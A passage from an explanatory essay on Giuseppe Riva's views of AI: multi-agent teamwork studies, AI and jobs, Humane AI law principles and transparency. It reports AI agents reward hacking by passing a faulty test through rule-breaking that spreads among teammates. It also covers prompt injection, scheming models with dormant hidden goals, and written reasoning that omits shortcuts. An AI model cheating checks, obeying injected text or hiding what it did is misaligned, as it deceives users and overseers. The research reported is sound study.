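This is an impressive result, but it does not refute Riva by itself. He had already accepted that computers can divide up a task, and Anthropic did not report how far a single agent would have got with the same amount of computing. A fair test has to separate the value of conversation from the value of extra attempts.

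Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reports a comparison by Choi and colleagues of two ways to use five copies of a model: taking their most common answer, or having them debate first. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for five copies that debated and 74.7% for five that voted without talking. Across nine studies, teams were on average about four percentage points less accurate than non-communicating systems that had several attempts or a matched budget.

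Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also explains that copies that have all read the same material have no new information to give one another, though discussion may still help them process it. If each agent holds a different piece of the evidence, however, talking can add information that no agent had alone. Suppose three agents each see one coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. They can only guess until they share what they saw. Even then, they have to communicate well. In his own experiment with divided evidence, the debating agents scored lower than random guessing would have.

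Other controlled comparisons partly support Riva. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat a team on questions that require several linked steps when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning text. They expected teams to become competitive when a single agent struggles to use all the material it is given. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared 260 arrangements with equal computing budgets. Whether teamwork helped depended most on how well one agent did alone, and beyond a certain level of ability, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. Anthropic, which sells such systems, says in *Building multi-agent systems* that customers often use a team where one agent would do better.

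*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a more literal test of "the sum of the parts" by Riedl. Agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target, knowing only whether the group's total was too high or too low. Riedl found synergy, meaning that the group's behaviour carried information that no agent's behaviour carried on its own. Synergy alone did not make a group successful, and groups did better when their members also took complementary roles and aligned with the common goal. Riva's claim is therefore too sweeping, although he was right to doubt that putting AIs together is enough to make them more capable.

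Interaction can also make AIs behave worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but in teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. For the other models, adding up what the members did alone would not have predicted the team's behaviour.

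These agents influenced one another, but that does not mean they shared an intention. The group's approval may have worked as permission, or the teammate's code may simply have shown them how to pass the test. Vaid finds some support for both explanations. The Fermat agents came closer to sharing an aim, because their map of theorems was a shared representation of their goal. Riva's definition of collective intention requires such a representation, but it also requires members to accept being bound by the aim, and no experiment here tested for that.

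Vaid's results suggest that whatever bound his agents together was weak. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In a separate experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, but every agent followed the rules on a second problem.

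## What does he expect for work, and how does he want AI kept under human control?

Riva expects AI to replace many existing occupations. He wants people to stay in control of it by making its decisions easier to understand, supervising it, and building human values and rights into its design.

### Jobs

In the May 2024 issue of *Mind*, Riva told Garzia that AI would have its greatest impact on the labour market. He said it would replace many of today's occupations and cause anxiety and economic uncertainty. He did not say how many jobs or by when, so the forecast is hard to check.

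The newspaper box beside Riva's December 2023 column wrongly attributes to AI both the 69 million jobs that might appear by 2027 and the 83 million that might disappear. The numbers almost certainly come from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023*, where they cover changes from every cause. The Forum asked 803 companies what they expected, and considered the green transition, the economy and shifts in supply chains as well as technology.

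The *Corriere*'s box therefore gives a misleading picture of technology. The employers expected new technology and wider digital access to create more jobs than they eliminated, and saw slow growth, shortages and inflation as the greatest risks. A reader of the box would conclude that AI was about to eliminate 14 million jobs worldwide. Fox Business' *WEF survey says world will shed 14 million jobs by 2027* puts that loss at about 2% of the 673 million jobs in the data. *Artificial intelligence revolution to displace 83m jobs by 2027* (Malinga, 2023), written for a South African news site, makes much the same mistake as the box.

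The Forum's 2025 edition gave separate figures for AI. Employers expected AI and information-processing technology to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million by 2030, out of 170 million created and 92 million displaced from all causes. They answered before the much more capable AI agents of 2026 existed, so their guesses may already be out of date.

Many economists study tasks rather than whole occupations, as Passerini and Seghezzi (2026) do in *IA, lavoro e trasformazione sociale*, their review of research on AI and work. An accounts clerk, for example, may enter invoices, chase late payers and explain an odd bill to an angry customer. If AI takes over only the invoices, the firm might keep all its clerks or cut them from three to one. In his remark about AI replacing occupations, Riva doesn't address how automating some tasks affects the number of jobs.

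Randstad's *L'impatto dell'intelligenza artificiale sui lavoratori italiani* (2025) rates occupations by their risk of automation, their exposure to AI and their suitability for machine learning. It presents the future of work as a matter of changing skills as well as replacement. Randstad is a staffing company, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its ratings measure what AI could do, not how many people employers have dismissed.

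### The Humane AI Architect

In the May 2025 issue of *Harvard Business Review Italia*, Riva, Massimo Chiriatti and Andrea Gaggioli also proposed a new job, the "Humane AI Architect", to connect technical work on AI with human values. According to Università Cattolica's *Humane AI Architect* (2025), the job requires knowledge of machine learning, moral philosophy, neuroscience and digital regulation. The article discusses the use of AI in justice, healthcare, finance and marketing.

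Suppose a hospital wants AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. An engineer can measure how often the ranking is right, and a lawyer can check whether the hospital may use the data. The architect might ask whether nurses can overrule the ranking, and whether it puts patients who describe their symptoms poorly at the back of the queue. These are good questions, but few people have all the skills on the list, and an architect who cannot delay a launch may achieve little.

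The job fits Riva's call, at a university event in May 2024, for a third way between the "apocalyptic and integrated". Umberto Eco used these labels for intellectuals who despised mass culture and those who welcomed it. The remark is a journalist's paraphrase in Università Cattolica's *The Crucial Role of Linguists in Business Artificial Intelligence*.

Another way to make AI at work more humane is to give workers a say in it. Riva and Chiriatti's edited book on Humane AI includes a chapter by Davide Bisi and Ivana Pais on social dialogue, meaning negotiation and consultation between employers and workers' representatives. An architect employed by the company might notice that a new system harms the staff, but the staff's representatives would have more reason to object.

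### Why he thinks AI needs supervision

In *Mind*, Garzia imagined asking an AI on a quantum supercomputer for a quick solution to pollution and climate change, and suggested that human feelings might only get in its way. Riva replied that having no emotions does not necessarily make AI better at deciding. He said that AIs "predicono il passato" ("predict the past") because developers build them from existing data, so they may not detect when the context changes. For example, a forecasting system trained on a shop's sales up to 2019 would have ordered the wrong goods for the first Covid lockdown.

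He added that AI cannot grasp the ethical nuances of a decision, and might therefore end pollution by eliminating the human species. This resembles a familiar thought experiment in AI safety, in which a machine does what people asked for instead of what they meant. But a lack of ethical understanding does not fully explain the danger. An AI capable of wiping out humanity would probably know that people did not want to die. The danger is that it would pursue its goal anyway. Its developers would have to make it act on human values as well as understand them.

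This is Riva's only known public remark about AI causing human extinction. He was responding to a journalist's scenario, and he did not say how likely he thought extinction was or how an AI would get the power to cause it. The remark is weak evidence that he worries much about the possibility.

### The comparison with hypnosis

In his academic work, Riva draws on his own field to argue for supervision. *Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025) argues that language models resemble hypnotised people in three ways.

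The first is that both respond automatically. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, which is hard when the word "red" appears in blue. Riva and colleagues cite evidence that hypnosis can make the task harder, because people read the word even more automatically. They say a language model also completes patterns automatically, even when it writes out its reasoning step by step.

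Hypnotised people and language models also monitor themselves poorly. Under hypnosis, people may confidently report memories of events that never happened, and a model may state an invented fact just as confidently. Finally, both depend heavily on the immediate context. A hypnotist's suggestion can override what someone knows, and a malicious instruction in the text a model reads can override its earlier instructions, which security researchers call "prompt injection".

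The paper explains these similarities with Norman and Shallice's model of how people control their actions. In this model, habits compete automatically to determine what a person does, and a supervisory system steps in when the situation is new or complex. Hypnosis impairs the supervisory system. A language model has no equivalent, so the user's prompt has to provide that control from outside.

The paper extends the comparison to scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A hypnotist can give a suggestion that lies dormant until a cue triggers it, and a model might likewise behave well until its circumstances change. The paper therefore suggests testing models over long tasks, after changes of instruction, and on tasks that force them to choose between their stated goal and a suspected hidden one.

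The paper describes the parallels between a hypnotised person and a language model as "functional, not literal", since the person has a body, emotions and a lifetime of memories, and the model has none of these. It also states that large models with extensive safety training are less suggestible than small ones.

Riva is less careful in his popular version for 360info, where he writes that language models cannot reason independently and have no internal means of evaluating what they produce. The journal article says they can monitor themselves to some extent, though unreliably. Yet later in the popular version, Riva cites Anthropic research that found some self-monitoring in advanced models, though it was fragile and inconsistent.

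### Which limits remain in 2026?

AI has since produced new mathematics, so the claim that models cannot reason for themselves and only "predict the past" has not held up. Riva and colleagues' recommendation to combine a fluent model with a separate system that catches its mistakes has held up better. Anthropic's Fermat agents used a similar arrangement. They did not have to be infallible because a computer checked every step of their proof.

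Models also still state false things with confidence, though some do so far more often than others. Many are still suggestible, like the agents in Vaid's experiments that began cheating after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. As for ethical nuance, today's chatbots can easily explain why eliminating humanity is a bad way to reduce pollution, but Vaid's results are a reason to watch what AI does as well as what it can explain.

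### Humane AI and the five principles

In the *Mind* interview, Riva said algorithms had to be transparent and comprehensible to reduce the risk of unethical decisions. He also wanted control and governance mechanisms to keep AI's decisions in line with human goals and values, a goal AI researchers call alignment.

He later developed these ideas under the name Humane AI, meaning AI designed around human well-being, rights and autonomy rather than performance alone. In their 2025 editorial, Riva and colleagues argued that developers who concentrate on efficiency may perpetuate biases, undermine people's autonomy and erode trust. In their February 2026 column, Boschetti and Riva wrote that "Humane AI is all you need", a play on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models.

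The column says Humane AI needs a law to match, and sets out Barbara Boschetti's five principles for one. They come from her chapter in the edited book, a chapter Riva and colleagues list as "Humane AI Law: a Manifesto". The column states each principle in a few sentences and does not apply them to a case. A hypothetical case can illustrate what they might require. A company uses AI to rank job applicants, rejects a woman of 55, and has to defend its decision in court.

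Boschetti distinguishes "human", a category, from "humane", a value. For Boschetti, keeping a human in the loop takes more than having a person approve what AI recommends. The developer must design the system for real collaboration, and the people using it must be properly prepared. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" 300 times a day would not meet this standard. The court might therefore ask whether the recruiter had the time, training and authority to overrule the ranking.

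Even good collaboration may not produce better decisions. The book includes a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. So the case for human oversight here rests partly on responsibility and dignity, not only on accuracy.

Boschetti and Riva argue that ethics and law cannot govern AI without each other, and they warn against "ethics washing", the use of ethics to avoid regulation. To answer the lawsuit, the developer would have to meet duties that the applicant could enforce, and a well-written code of ethics would not be enough.

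Under the principle of keeping AI within the circuit of rights, fundamental rights are the backbone of AI rather than limits added later. The developer would have to check the system for age discrimination before selling it, instead of waiting for a rejected applicant to complain. The column also objects to AI that turns people into instruments for its own continuous training. This suggests that the company should not train the system on the woman's CV merely because she applied for a job.

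**Remember the material world.** The digital revolution depends on bodies, ecosystems, and physical space and time, and the column calls its energy and water use unsustainable. It proposes reaffirming *habeas corpus*, the legal protection against unlawful detention, and adding a *habeas mundum*, which extends the idea from the body to the world. A developer could measure and publish the energy and water its system uses. But the principle would hardly help the applicant, who is harmed by that use no more than anyone else.

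The column calls for preserving people's ability to change things, and warns that AI may trap them in a sterile performance that simulates change without producing any. For example, a ranking system trained on a company's past hires might keep choosing the same kind of people while the company presented its recruitment as modern. This is Riva's point about predicting the past in a legal setting. A court could deal with the discrimination, but it is hard to see how it would decide whether a company had preserved people's freedom to design the future.

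Boschetti's first three principles could become legal duties fairly easily, while the last two are closer to political aims. Riva and colleagues summarise Paolo Benanti's afterword to the book as arguing that ethics must also be translatable into computational language. The first three principles would be difficult to translate, and the fifth perhaps impossible. Another contributor, Della Morte, notes in *Regulating the Unprecedented* that scholars disagree on how far legal systems can govern AI.

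### Existing law

Some of what Boschetti and Riva want is already in European law. Berlucchi's *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence* reports how Lucilla Sioli, the European Commission official who led work on the AI Act, explained it at an HTLab event. The rules get stricter as a use gets riskier. The EU bans some uses, such as social credit, and chatbots must make clear to users that they are machines. Companies must have high-risk systems, such as those for hiring people, certified before marketing them, so the company in the example would have had obligations before the woman applied.

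Italy also has its own law, Law 132 of 2025. According to the legal scholar Camilla Burelli, its first article aims to put human self-determination at the centre of activities involving AI, so that citizens can make informed choices. It also aims to make Italy more competitive. In *Umanesimo digitale e sovranità regolatoria*, Faini (2026) sees a "digital humanism" behind both the European and the Italian rules.

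Riva has made no known public comment on the strengths or weaknesses of either law. He introduced the Humane Technology Lab's AI Act event on 17 May 2024, but Berlucchi quotes him only as calling AI a crucial issue and welcoming the success of the series. The 2026 column calls a solid legal framework urgent but mentions neither law, so it is unclear whether its authors want new legislation, stricter enforcement or a different interpretation of existing European rules.

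### Can transparency do what Riva asks of it?

The reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer may not provide the transparency Riva wants. Google reported in October 2026 that a model's written reasoning can omit the shortcuts it takes, so someone who read only the reasoning could believe that the model had done a task properly when it had not.

A court that relied on the hiring system's own explanation could have the same problem, though that does not mean written reasoning is usually misleading.

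Riva knows that explanations can mislead. *Automatic minds* points out that hypnotised people invent plausible but false reasons for what they do, and recommends checking models' explanations for similar signs. It also proposes making models justify why they accepted an instruction, but those justifications would need checking too. In his 2025 paper on AI as cognitive infrastructure, Riva cites an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford on the limits of transparency as an ideal. He did not mention such doubts in *Mind*, where he called transparency essential.

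A court can learn more by testing the system. The woman's lawyer could ask the company to run her application again with her age changed from 55 to 35 and everything else the same. If she rises from 80th place to 5th, the judge has strong evidence of discrimination, whatever reasons the AI gives. This would require the company to keep her application and the exact version of the system that ranked it, and to let an independent expert use both.
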